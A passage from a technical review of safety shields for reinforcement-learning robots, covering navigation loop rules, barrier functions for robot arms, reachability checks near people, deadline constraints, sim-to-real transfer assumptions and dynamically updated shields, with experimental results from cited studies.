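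The loop rule is why the offline check matters. The collision rules always allow the robot to stand still, but the loop rule eventually forbids this, along with every other action the robot has already tried in the same place. A robot in a tight corner may then have no allowed action left. In tests without a prior check, this happened in 336 of 500 episodes when the shield remembered 100 steps and distinguished only 3 kinds of action. With 30 kinds of action, it never happened in 500 episodes, but the check proved that it still could. The robot can try all 30 kinds in one place within 100 steps, though it would rarely do so by chance.

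While the robot runs, the program first checks the policy's action against the rules and allows it if it satisfies them. Otherwise, an optimizer searches for the safe action whose turning rate is closest to the requested one. According to the article's longer preprint (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024), if the optimizer exceeds its time limit, the robot takes any safe action that a separate solver finds. The offline check guarantees that a safe action exists, but not that the solver will find it in time. The algorithm sets no time limit for the solver, and the preprint lists real-time operation as an open problem.

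Kim and colleagues tested two fully trained policies, two from an earlier stage of training, and one fully trained policy that they deprived of its lidar readings. All had trained with PPO and without a shield. The table shows how often the robot reached its target, with collision rates in brackets, averaged over five seeds with 100 runs each:

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, nearest safe action |
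|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% (3%) | 87% (0%) | 90% (0%) | 92% (0%) |
| Expert B | 88% (3%) | 87% (0%) | 90% (0%) | 90% (0%) |
| Moderate A | 77% (1%) | 76% (0%) | 79% (0%) | 80% (0%) |
| Moderate B | 85% (4%) | 85% (0%) | 87% (0%) | 87% (0%) |
| Without lidar | 22% (78%) | 40% (0%) | 47% (1%) | 69% (1%) |

For the four ordinary policies, the collision rules prevented the few collisions and hardly affected success. The loop rule added two or three percentage points to the success rate, which is no more than the typical variation between seeds. The effects were clearer for the policy without lidar. The collision rules prevented all its collisions, but 60% of its runs then timed out. With the loop rule and the search for the nearest safe action, its success rate rose to 69%. The robot still had the direction of its target, so staying close to the requested turn probably kept it heading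 the right way.

That policy also had a few collisions with the full shield on. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the lidar's limited view and expect more rays to prevent them. With 23 rays, neighbouring rays are about 27 centimetres apart at one metre, so the corner of an obstacle can fit between them. The proof covers the rules about the lidar readings, so the robot can satisfy all of them and still collide with an obstacle that no ray has hit.

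They also trained policies with a constrained form of PPO, which is designed to limit collisions during learning. The best five of 50 policies still collided in 5% to 9% of runs, more often than the two ordinary experts. In a separate test, four simulated particles had to cross a shared space while keeping a minimum distance. Without a shield, 34% to 47% of runs ended in a collision because the policies had not learned to keep the particles apart. With the shield, no runs ended in a collision, and the success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%.

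The offline check can be too strict because it also rejects rules that fail only in states the shielded robot can never reach. According to Kim and colleagues, a major obstacle to using the method on other robots is writing rules that are both reasonable and realizable.

### Three meanings of "shield" for robot arms

The word "shield" covers very different mechanisms in research on manipulators, as robot arms are also called. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, taught two robots to cook and serve hot dogs. Ji, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Safe Control of Continuum Manipulator Using Shielded Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a flexible surgical instrument. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, simulated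 an arm working next to a person. None of them solved a safety game, and only the hot-dog study used an automaton:

| Study | Automaton | What limits the actions | Where learning took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Divides the task into stages; supplies rewards and forbidden conditions | Control barrier function | Simulation |
| Ji and colleagues | None | Smaller steps near the target | Simulation, then also on the physical robot |
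| Thumm and Althoff | None | Reachability check and emergency stop | Simulation |

### An automaton for the task, a barrier for safety

Li and colleagues write the whole task in temporal logic, including the recipe and general facts such as "the gripper cannot be open and closed at once". A program turns the formula into an automaton, with 22 states for cooking and 8 for serving. The reward measures how close the robot is to meeting the condition for leaving the automaton's current state, which guides the learner through the recipe stage by stage.

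The automaton also has trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task correctly. The conditions for entering a trap state become constraints for a control barrier function. Let h be the value of this function, for example the gripper's distance from a forbidden region. The filter adds the smallest correction to the learner's action that ensures

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

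where α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a gripper 10 centimetres from the grill must still be at least 8 centimetres away after the next step, and at least 6.4 after the one after that. It can approach the grill but never reach it.

The constraints change as the task progresses, so a rule about order becomes a series of simple rules about position. In a smaller example, a robot must visit region A or B before region C and always avoid region D. At first the filter blocks both C and D. Once the robot has visited A, the automaton moves to its next state and the filter blocks only D.

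The robots trained with PPO in a simulator for six hours on cooking and three hours on serving. With the filter on, the barrier values stayed positive throughout training. Without it, the learner gradually learned to avoid the forbidden regions but violated the rules during training. The filter also improved the final policies. Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to longer episodes and a simpler learning problem.

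They then ran the policies on a physical Jaco arm and a physical Baxter robot, while a motion-capture system tracked the plates, the grill and the ketchup. The transfer worked without further training because the policy outputs only a path for the gripper, and the robots' own controllers follow it. Working only with the gripper's path also limits the safety claim. The barrier function uses a simple linear model of the gripper's motion and ignores the rest of the arm, so it would not stop an elbow from hitting the grill. Safety also depends on how accurately the arm follows the path. The hardware evidence is a video demonstration, without counts of successes and violations over many runs.

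### Smaller steps near the target

Ji and colleagues worked with a continuum manipulator, which bends along its whole length. The flexible part is 30 millimetres long and 8 millimetres thick, and four motors bend it by pulling cables. Such instruments could reach places inside the body that rigid ones cannot, but their motion is hard to model, especially when they press against tissue.

One deep Q-network controls bending up and down, and another controls bending left and right. Each chooses among four cable movements of up to 0.2 millimetres. When the tip is within 2 millimetres of its target, the shield scales these movements down so that the largest is a tenth of the remaining distance, but never less than 0.05 millimetres. Without this scaling, the tip tends to oscillate around the target.

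The networks first trained in simulation without the shield, for around 80 episodes with a single target point. They continued learning during the tests on the physical instrument, which helped them adapt to conditions absent from the simulation. The average tracking error (root mean square) stayed below a millimetre when Ji and colleagues attached weights to the instrument, placed soft obstacles in its way, or let a rigid object collide with it.

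These results show that the controller is accurate, but they don't test a shield in the sense of a verified component. The scaling rule defines no forbidden region and sets no limit on the force against tissue. If the target lay behind a blood vessel, the shield would not stop the instrument from pushing through the vessel. Ji and colleagues also chose the 2-millimetre distance by trial and error.

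### Stopping before a person can touch the arm

Thumm and Althoff give a guarantee about people: the arm must have stopped completely before anyone could touch it. The learner chooses new target positions for the six joints five times a second. The shield checks the motion 250 times a second, as follows:

1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of the intended motion, followed by braking to a full stop.
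2. It computes all the space the arm could occupy until it has stopped.
3. It computes all the space the person could occupy in the same time, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the next 4 milliseconds. Otherwise, it brakes along the last path that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so the argument holds indefinitely. The program encloses body parts and arm segments in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) to keep the computation short. A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

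Checking so often lets the arm work much closer to people. With the study's settings, a joint at full speed needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a hand can move 45 centimetres in that time. If the shield checked only when the learner chose a new target, it would have to verify the whole 0.2-second action plus the stop. The hand could then move 85 centimetres, and the arm would have to keep nearly twice as far away. (Both figures leave out the arm's own movement and measurement errors.)

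In simulation, a recorded human figure walked to the table and used a wrench. When the arm's goals were random, the unshielded learner hit the person in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded one never did while moving. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. Another 10% of the shielded learner's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the safety standard permits, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

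With random goals, most paths were free and the unshielded learner learned slightly faster. The shield made more difference when the person stood on the shortest path. The unshielded learner then collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of later episodes, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded learner found a way around the person. The unshielded learner had too little time to find one because collisions ended its episodes early.

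The guarantee assumes that sensors locate every human joint within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. The person's movements were also recorded in advance, so they never reacted to the robot. Sudden stops may be safe, but they are unpleasant for people and hard on the motors. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes two methods meant to make them rarer. In both, a program checks each of the learner's actions in full before the robot starts it. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, one method tries random alternatives until one passes, and the other looks for a safe position near the intended one. The fast check still runs during the action, so neither method affects the guarantee.

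They report few emergency stops and no safety violations, and also demonstrated the approach on a physical six-joint arm near people. In one of their simulated tasks, a simple penalty for each stop worked poorly because a value of 0.01 had no effect and 0.1 made the agent avoid stops at the expense of the task. This supports Krasowski and colleagues' warning that the penalty they recommend may need careful tuning.

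### When the task requires contact

The Munich group's shield stops the arm before it touches a person, so the arm cannot hand anyone a tool. The simulation benchmark *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) adds a second mode that allows contact once the arm has slowed to 5 millimetres per second, which is painless but very slow.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) lets a robot arm move faster by distinguishing two kinds of contact. The arm may exert much more force when it can only push a hand aside than when it could clamp the hand against a table. The shield uses reachability analysis to determine which kind of contact is possible, then keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part concerned. In experiments, the arm met these limits and performed significantly better than with earlier methods.

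*ContactRL* (2025) uses a simpler energy limit to keep contact forces below 50 newtons. It allows at most 0.3 joules for a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, which corresponds to a speed of 0.8 metres per second. However, force also depends on stopping distance. At 0.3 joules, the average force is 50 newtons if soft tissue stops the gripper in 6 millimetres, but 300 newtons if bone stops it in 1 millimetre. The limit therefore works only for contacts at least as soft as those the researchers chose it for.

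### Rules with deadlines

Robots that learn for long periods must also do some tasks, such as recharging, on time. Adding a deadline to "eventually reach the charger" turns it into a safety rule in the narrow sense, because a robot that has gone 90 steps without charging has broken the rule "charge at least every 90 steps".

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces deadlines throughout training. It uses signal temporal logic, which attaches time windows to the operators "always" and "eventually". The method does not use an automaton. A planning algorithm puts the required visits in a feasible order, and a control barrier function ensures that the robot leaves for each one in time.

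The barrier value is the spare time that the robot has left. For a single target it is

b = τ − (d + v · τ) / (u − w),

where τ is the time until the deadline, d the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed, and w the strongest disturbance. The formula assumes that the target moves away at full speed and that the disturbance always slows the robot down. Suppose a charger is 30 metres away and can move 0.2 metres per step. The robot can move 1 metre per step, the disturbance can take away 0.1 of that, and 60 steps remain. In the worst case, the robot has to travel 42 metres at 0.9 metres per step, which takes about 47 steps. It can therefore spend about 13 more steps on its main task.

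At each step, the filter corrects the learner's action just enough to keep the spare time from running out. The learner can explore freely when there is plenty of spare time, but the filter steers the robot more strongly towards the charger as that time shrinks. If the robot makes several visits in a row, the calculation includes the travel time between them.

Yüksel and colleagues tested this with SAC in two simulations, using 300-step episodes. In the first, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers at least every 90 steps, and it satisfied the rule 99.56% of the time during training. In the second, it had to reach one moving target within 60 steps and another between steps 150 and 180, stay at each for 10 steps, and recharge every 110 steps. The satisfaction rate fell to 95.2%. The robot also earned less reward than an unconstrained learner because it had to keep leaving the area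 where the reward was.

Most of the misses were late arrivals. The filter may relax its constraint when the robot's top speed is too low to satisfy it, and Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is then bounded. However, the bound depends on how far the filter relaxes the constraint, so engineers cannot know the maximum delay in advance. For a physical robot, they would need to set the deadline well before the battery is empty.

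The simulated robot could also move in any direction immediately. A wheeled robot may have to turn first, and a drone needs time to change its velocity. Either delay would use up some of the spare time. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the turning time to the formula but leave a full analysis of such robots open.

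## Carrying a shield from simulation to a physical robot

In many shielding experiments, the simulator follows the same assumptions as the shield, but a physical robot may slip, misread a sensor or brake late. Learned policies often handle such differences badly because training fits them to the details of the simulator. A shield's abstract model can be less accurate than a policy's training simulator needs to be, as long as it includes everything that matters for safety.

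### The argument for transfer

The case for trusting a shield on hardware rests on four premises:

1. The abstraction includes everything relevant to safety that the real robot and its surroundings can do.
2. The sensors correctly report the facts the shield uses, such as cell and speed.
3. The robot carries out each command within the decision step.
4. The robot starts in the winning region.

If all four are true, the model contains everything the physical robot does, so the safety proof also applies to the robot.

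This argument does not depend on the learned policy, so the guarantee carries over even if the policy transfers badly. For example, the robot in Jin and colleagues' changed grid worlds stayed safe because the shield's model described the new grid. Their theorem requires the model to contain every transition that can occur, however unlikely.

If a shielded robot never breaks the rule in a simulator, that is evidence that the abstraction covers the simulator, but not that it covers the physical robot.

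### Behaviour outside the model

No number of trials can prove that an abstraction includes everything. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that earlier methods for moving a safe agent into the real world worked only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same, which they don't in most applications.

The original shield construction handles such changes poorly. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the shield. This is necessary because otherwise the environment player could win the game by doing something impossible. But in their construction all such behaviour leads to a single "paradise state", from which no action can lose the game, so the shield allows every action. A single unexpected event therefore disables the shield permanently and without warning.

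Suppose the corridor robot brakes in (3, 1) and the brake fails. Under the model, braking there can lead only to (3, 0), but the robot arrives in (4, 1). A shield that follows the construction literally would let the learner accelerate into the wall. A shield that reads the cell and speed afresh at every step would look up (4, 1) in its table and forbid accelerating. The guarantee then resumes from (4, 1) if nothing else unexpected happens.

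A monitor can at least report the lapse. The abstraction is an automaton that enters an error state when an observation contradicts the model, so the engineer only has to connect that state to an alarm and a fallback. For robots that have left the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

The monitor may raise the alarm too late to prevent a crash. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues implies that the robot cannot break the rule before the model has failed, but both can happen in the same step. If the robot accelerates at (2, 1) and slides one cell too far, the monitor raises the alarm when the robot arrives in (5, 2), where no action can prevent the crash.

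### Sensors, commands and the starting state

A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings rather than with the robot's true state, so it can miss a constant sensor error. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3 at speed 1, but its sensor always reports a position one cell too low. The shield looks up (2, 1) and allows the robot to accelerate. The robot moves to cell 5 and the sensor reports cell 4, as the model predicts, so the monitor raises no alarm. The shield then makes the robot brake, which would be safe in cell 4, but the robot is in cell 5 and hits the wall.

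If the engineer knows how large the error can be, the shield can allow only actions that are safe in every cell consistent with the reading, as it does when information arrives late. If a reading of cell 2 could mean the true cell is 3, the shield would forbid accelerating. This does not help when a camera or laser scanner misses an obstacle completely, because there is no reading to add a margin to.

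A filter can still be useful with imperfect sensors. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) describes a mechanism that suppresses risky actions by an adjustable factor. In simulation, switching it on only for testing raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92%. On the physical robot, it helped with curtains and large boxes, which were not in the training environment and which the policy could not handle alone. But the robot still collided in 8% of the simulated episodes, which is far short of a proven safety guarantee.

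The premise about commands fails when a motor or brake does not respond as the model assumes. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) distinguish nominal safety, which means making the right decisions, from functional safety, which also covers hardware and software faults. They observe that research on shielded learning has concentrated on nominal safety. A shield may correctly order a robot to brake but have no fallback if the brake is broken.

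The starting state is the easiest premise to check, because one look-up shows whether it is in the winning region. But for a rule with memory, the starting state includes the state of the safety automaton. If a robot restarts after two steps on a marked cell and the counter returns to zero, the shield will let it stay there for two more steps. A person who pushes the robot or puts it down somewhere else also creates a new starting state that nobody has checked.

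### A brake that may fail once

Engineers can repair a model that is too narrow by adding the missing behaviour, but some additions restrict the robot more than others. If the model lets a brake fail any number of times, a shield with an absolute guarantee will never let the robot move. Engineers can avoid this by using a probabilistic shield, or they can keep the guarantee absolute by limiting how many faults the model allows.

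Suppose the corridor robot's brake may fail at most once on the way to the wall, and a failed brake leaves the speed unchanged. Once the failure has happened, the original table applies, with cell 5 as the last safe cell at speed 1 and cell 4 at speed 2. Before the failure, the robot needs room for it:

- At speed 1, a failed brake carries the robot one cell further at the same speed. It must still be in cell 5 or earlier, so the last safe cell is now 4.
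- At speed 2, a failed brake carries it two cells further. It must still be in cell 4 or earlier, so the last safe cell is now 2.

Until the brake has failed, the shield therefore allows these actions:

| Cell | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | none |
| 4 | hold | brake | none |
| 5 | hold | none | none |

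A robot whose brake works can no longer drive into cell 5. If it starts from rest in cell 1, it can also never reach speed 2, because it could not reach that speed before arriving in cell 4. It needs three steps to get to cell 4, compared with two under the original shield.

Each further failure allowed in the model moves the limit back by another cell at speed 1 and by two cells at speed 2. With two failures, the last safe cell at speed 2 would be cell 0. The shield must also track whether the brake has already failed, which doubles the number of states.

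The engineer still has to justify the limit, because a second brake failure would take the robot outside the new abstraction, just as a single failure took it outside the old one.

### Learned and reachability-based alternatives

Other researchers let the robot or a neural network learn where the danger lies. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, add a practice stage between simulation and deployment. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, put the same filter under several different controllers of a four-legged robot. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues enlarge the forbidden area whenever the robot's predictions fail. Of the approaches in the table, only the conservative abstraction uses an automaton and a safety game:

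| Approach | Source of the safe set | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative abstraction | Safety game | No violations if the four premises are true | Depends on the shield |
| Hsu and colleagues | Reachability, learned by trial and error | Lower bound of 70–90% on average performance and safety in new environments | Simulation and a physical robot in 10 indoor spaces |
| Lin and colleagues | Reachability, calculated and then learned by a network | Limit on how often the network is badly wrong in simulated environments | Simulation and 100 filtered runs on a physical robot |
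| Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues | Known unsafe cells and a learned one-step prediction | None | Grid world |

These guarantees are hard to rank. A lower bound of 80% allows failure in up to one room in five. A safety game allows no failures, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about the physical robot, and nobody can say how likely that assumption is to hold.

### A practice stage before deployment

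Hsu and colleagues' robot navigates rooms using only a colour camera. The usual remedy for differences between simulation and reality is domain randomization, which varies features such as camera position, room layout and wall texture during training. Their paper, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022), criticizes earlier work of this kind for not explicitly addressing safety. A robot that has learned to ignore crashes in a simulator will tend to ignore them in a real building.

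The robot trains first in a simulator, the "Sim" stage, and then in "Lab", which is more realistic and where safety matters more. It has two policies, one for reaching the goal and a backup only for avoiding danger. A third network, the safety critic, estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure. If the estimate passes a threshold, the backup takes over. This protects the robot both while it explores in Lab and after deployment.

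Hsu and colleagues trained their critic on a signal that grows as the robot approaches an obstacle, and compared it with two earlier critics that learn only from whether a failure occurred. Their critic marked a wider zone around obstacles as unsafe, and the robot had significantly fewer safety violations with it, both in Lab training and after deployment.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a randomly chosen policy will do in new environments than in those used for training. After the Sim stage the robot has a whole distribution of policies, and Lab training shifts this distribution towards those that work best. A common form of the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average success rate falls by no more than

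√((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

where N is the number of training environments and K measures how far training has shifted the distribution. With 1,000 environments, K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 10 percentage points. Policies that succeed in 90% of the training environments would then succeed in at least 80% of new ones on average.

Hsu and colleagues obtained bounds between 70% and 90%. These cover the whole system, including the backup policy and the critic, so they hold even if the critic is wrong. But they require new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones, and a real building may contain glass doors or stairs that none of the training rooms had. Each bound is also an average, so the robot could still fail every time in one particular room.

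The researchers tested the system on a four-legged robot in 10 real indoor spaces, with three runs in each. Thirty runs can reveal a major failure to transfer from simulation, but they are too few to confirm a bound of this kind precisely.

### One filter under many controllers

Lin and colleagues separate the filter from the policy, as automaton-based shields do. On their robot, a Unitree Go1, one program chooses a forward speed and turning rate, and another moves the legs accordingly. The filter checks only the speed and turning rate. Its model reduces the robot to a position and heading, and treats everything else, including slipping feet and badly executed commands, as a disturbance that pushes the robot in the worst possible direction.

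For each state, a program calculates how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it steered as safely as possible against the worst disturbance. If this value is positive, the robot can avoid a collision. The calculation is a continuous version of the safety game and takes too long to repeat for every new room. The researchers therefore ran it for 1,000 random arrangements of round obstacles, with disturbances of up to 1 metre per second in position and 2 radians per second in turning. They then trained a neural network to predict the value from a laser scan and the size of the disturbance.

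While the robot walks, the filter estimates the disturbance by comparing the robot's movement with what the model predicted. If the robot should have moved 2 metres in two seconds but moved 2.6, the disturbance is 0.3 metres per second. The filter collects these estimates for two seconds, drops the outliers and adds a margin. On a slippery floor the estimate rises, and the filter intervenes earlier. When the robot stops behaving as predicted, the filter widens its model to allow for larger disturbances, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues would switch itself off.

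The network can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues compared 10 million of its predictions with exact values for environments it had not trained on. They had to subtract 0.22 metres from every prediction to keep the share of dangerous overestimates below 10%, 0.49 metres to keep it below 1%, and nearly a metre to keep it below 0.1%. They chose 0.49 metres. The 1% refers to states in randomly generated environments, not collisions per run, and they state that the result does not carry over directly to the real world.

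The physical robot had to walk through a maze, first on a normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. The table shows the number of collisions in each set of 10 runs. The "careful" planner tries to avoid obstacles, while the "naive" one heads straight for the goal.

| Controller | Normal floor, no filter | Normal floor, filter | Oily floor, no filter | Oily floor, filter |
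|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learned policy | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Careful planner, learned gait | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Naive planner, learned gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Careful planner, model-based gait | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Naive planner, model-based gait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Across all five controllers, the filter reduced collisions from 31 to 1 in 50 runs on the normal floor, and from 48 to 9 in 50 runs on the oily floor. Three filtered runs timed out. The fast learned policy comes from an earlier system, Agile But Safe, which has its own learned safety mechanism. With that mechanism, the robot collided once on the normal floor and eight times on the oily floor. One would expect this from a safety mechanism that cannot adjust when the floor changes.

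In the simulations, the filter depended heavily on measuring the disturbance. With the naive planner, 80% of runs ended in a collision without the filter and 8% with it. When Lin and colleagues removed the disturbance estimate, the collision rate was 79%, even though the filter was active 61% of the time in successful runs. A high override rate is therefore no evidence that a filter protects the robot. The full filter also reduced the robot's average speed with this planner from 1.7 to 1.04 metres per second.

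Lin and colleagues give several reasons for the remaining collisions. The real disturbance may exceed the estimate, the network may be wrong, and the estimate takes time to adjust when the floor changes. Each estimate uses the previous two seconds of data, and the filter combines the estimates from the last two seconds, so data from the old floor can affect the result for up to four seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 4 metres in that time.

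Caution could make the robot stall in narrow spaces. To get it through cluttered corridors, the researchers discarded all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and removed the 0.49-metre margin. The error limit therefore did not apply in these corridors, where the robot had the least room.

*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025) also adapts a shield to hidden properties of the robot or its surroundings and limits prediction errors statistically. Its shield significantly reduced violations under unfamiliar conditions, but only in simulated benchmarks.

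### Keeping further away after a surprise

Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues address the period just after the environment has changed, when the shield's model is out of date. Their shield predicts the robot's next cell with a small neural network and blocks moves into known unsafe cells. When a prediction is wrong, it also forbids the cells around each unsafe one. This extra zone, the "fear field", is as wide as the prediction error. If the shield predicted a move of one cell and the robot moved two, the error is one cell, so the shield forbids every cell directly beside a hole.

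Meanwhile, the program collects 1,000 steps of data and retrains the prediction network. The extra zone disappears once 800 predictions in a row are correct. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method for drones by Christopher Lazarus and co-authors, which used a fixed-width safety margin. Such a margin is hard to choose and does not adapt to the situation.

They tested the method in a 10 × 10 grid with 16 holes. The floor was normal at first, then became slippery, so that every action carried the robot one cell too far, and finally returned to normal. The table shows the mean rate of unsafe states over 50 trials of 700 episodes:

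| Method | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Q-learning without a shield | 0.772% |
| Shield | 0.0156% |
| Shield with fear field | 0.0018% |

The fear field reduced the remaining violations by almost nine tenths, but 40% of the trials still had at least one. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues blame inaccurate retraining. The zone also has no width until a prediction fails, so nothing protects the robot on its first slippery step. In 2 of the 50 trials, the robot never relearned its task after the floor returned to normal, because it kept falling into a hole before it could collect enough useful data to correct the model.

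The slippery floor in this test was also unusually easy to detect, because it changed every move by exactly one cell. On a real floor, grip varies from place to place, so the error measured in one spot may be smaller than the error in the next. The researchers propose a future test on a warehouse vehicle whose wheel grip changes.

### Allowing a fixed number of failures

An older method accepts that a few accidents will happen during the transfer. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained two policies for a legged robot in simulation, one for walking and a protective one for not falling over. A network estimated how safe each state was, assuming the robot took one more step with the walking policy and then switched to the protective one. In a new environment, the robot started with the protective policy alone. It then used the walking policy in less and less safe states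 until it fell.

The program then moved that threshold back slightly and adjusted a second one, which determined when the robot could return to walking after a dangerous moment. With a single threshold, the robot had tended to switch back and forth between the policies and get into states that neither could handle. The search for the second threshold also ended at the first fall, so the robot fell at most twice.

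The limit of two falls applies only during the search for thresholds, not afterwards when the robot uses them. The method also assumes that the protective policy is more robust to new conditions than the walking policy. This is plausible for a robot that can stand still, but not for one that is already moving fast. Yu and colleagues tested the method only by moving robots from one simulated environment to another. Two falls may be acceptable for a small walking robot, but two collisions would not be for a robot arm beside a person.

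## Changing the shield while the robot runs

A shield computed before deployment fits one rule and one model of how the robot moves, and either may go out of date while the robot is running. Discovering a new obstacle adds a place the robot must never enter, which changes the rule but not the model. If the robot's tyres wear smooth, it moves differently, so the shield needs a new model even though the rule is the same.

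In both cases the danger depends on whether the shield becomes stricter or more lenient. If it becomes stricter, the robot may already be in a state from which it cannot keep the new rule. Suppose the corridor robot is in (4, 2), which is safe with the wall at cell 6, when a box comes into view in cell 5. The robot will hit the box even if it brakes immediately. If the shield becomes more lenient, every state that was safe remains safe, but the guarantee now depends on the evidence for the change. If that evidence is wrong, the shield allows actions that it should still forbid.

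### One shield for each possible obstacle

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that drives through unknown territory. The obstacles never move, but the shield receives only the positions of those inside a square around the robot. Obstacles enter and leave this square as the robot drives, so the safety rule that the shield enforces can change at every step.

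Corsi and colleagues compute a set of shields beforehand, each for a single blocked cell. The coarsest grid in the study divides the square into 400 cells, so it needs 400 shields. If the robot then detects obstacles in 12 cells, the program takes the 12 corresponding shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. Preparing a separate shield for every arrangement of obstacles would be impossible, because each cell can be free or blocked, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

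This intersection can contain dead ends. If one obstacle is ahead on the left and another is ahead on the right, the shield for the left obstacle lets the robot swerve right, the shield for the right obstacle lets it swerve left, and no action satisfies both. Cano Córdoba's car-park shields, one per pedestrian, have the same weakness. Corsi and colleagues' program removes the dead ends by deleting every state without a common action, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeating this until nothing changes. Ordinary shields are computed backward in the same way, but this computation is faster because the intersection has already discarded many unsafe actions. They prove that the result is the same as a shield computed from scratch, so it is still maximally permissive for the abstraction.

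### Handing over from one shield to the next

An obstacle may lie just outside the square, where the shield has no information. Corsi and colleagues make the most cautious assumption, that everything outside is blocked, so each shield keeps the robot inside the area it can currently observe.

The corridor table shows how this affects speed. If the robot can see only two free cells ahead, the third counts as a wall, so the robot is in the same position as in cell 3 of the table and may not accelerate from speed 1 to speed 2. If it can see three free cells ahead, it is in the same position as in cell 2 and may drive at speed 2. The range of the sensors therefore limits the robot's speed, even in an empty corridor.

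Sometimes the new shield still has no safe action for the robot's current state. The square moves with the robot, so ground that was in view one step ago may now lie outside it and count as blocked, while a new obstacle appears on the other side. When this happens, the program keeps using the old shield until a new one covers the robot's state. The old shield remains valid because the cells it treated as free are still free. Corsi and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the robot safe and always leaves it an allowed action, provided that the robot starts with a valid shield and all obstacles are stationary, so the proof does not cover a pedestrian who walks into a free cell.

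### How long the adaptation takes

The computation done beforehand took 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer. The square had sides of 2 units, and the robot moved at up to 0.4 units per second.

| Cell width | Building the abstraction | Computing the single-obstacle shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, each adaptation of the shield during the run took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. This was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield at every step, with the largest speedup on the finest grid.

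These times are still too long for the robot in the model, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A 2-second adaptation spans 20 decisions. The published procedure computes the new shield before it chooses the next action, so a physical robot would have to wait. Waiting is also risky, because the model includes disturbances of up to 0.01 units per step. Over 20 steps, these could push a stationary robot 0.2 units, or two cells of the coarsest grid.

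Based on the handover rule, the robot could keep driving under the old shield while another processor computes the new one, then switch once the new shield covers the robot's current state. Corsi and colleagues did not test this remedy. With stationary obstacles it would be safe, and a late shield would only delay the robot. At full speed the robot covers 0.8 units in 2 seconds, which takes it most of the way to the edge of the old square, where it would have to slow down or turn back. If obstacles can move, the old shield may no longer be valid, so the new one has to be ready within the decision step.

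The experiments took place only in simulation. The policy had the whole map, while the shield had only the square. The robot never broke the safety rule but sometimes got stuck.

### When the model is unknown

If engineers lack a model, they have to build the shield from data, and the robot may do harm while collecting it. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, assume almost nothing and learn an automaton from the robot's own runs. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, assume much more, starting with a model that is complete except for a few unknown quantities. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and the RECREG method of Goodall and Belardinelli fall between these two in how much they assume, since both estimate how likely each transition is or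 how risky each action is.

| Method | What the data determine | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Waga and colleagues | The whole automaton | Yes, because untried actions count as safe |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Transition probabilities or a safety critic | Yes, beyond the risk limit, unless the probabilities are known beforehand |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Ranges for transition probabilities | In the simulator that supplies the samples; afterwards within the risk limit, with 95% confidence |
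| Feng and colleagues | Bounds on unknown quantities | Only with a probability below a preset budget |

### Learning an automaton from violations

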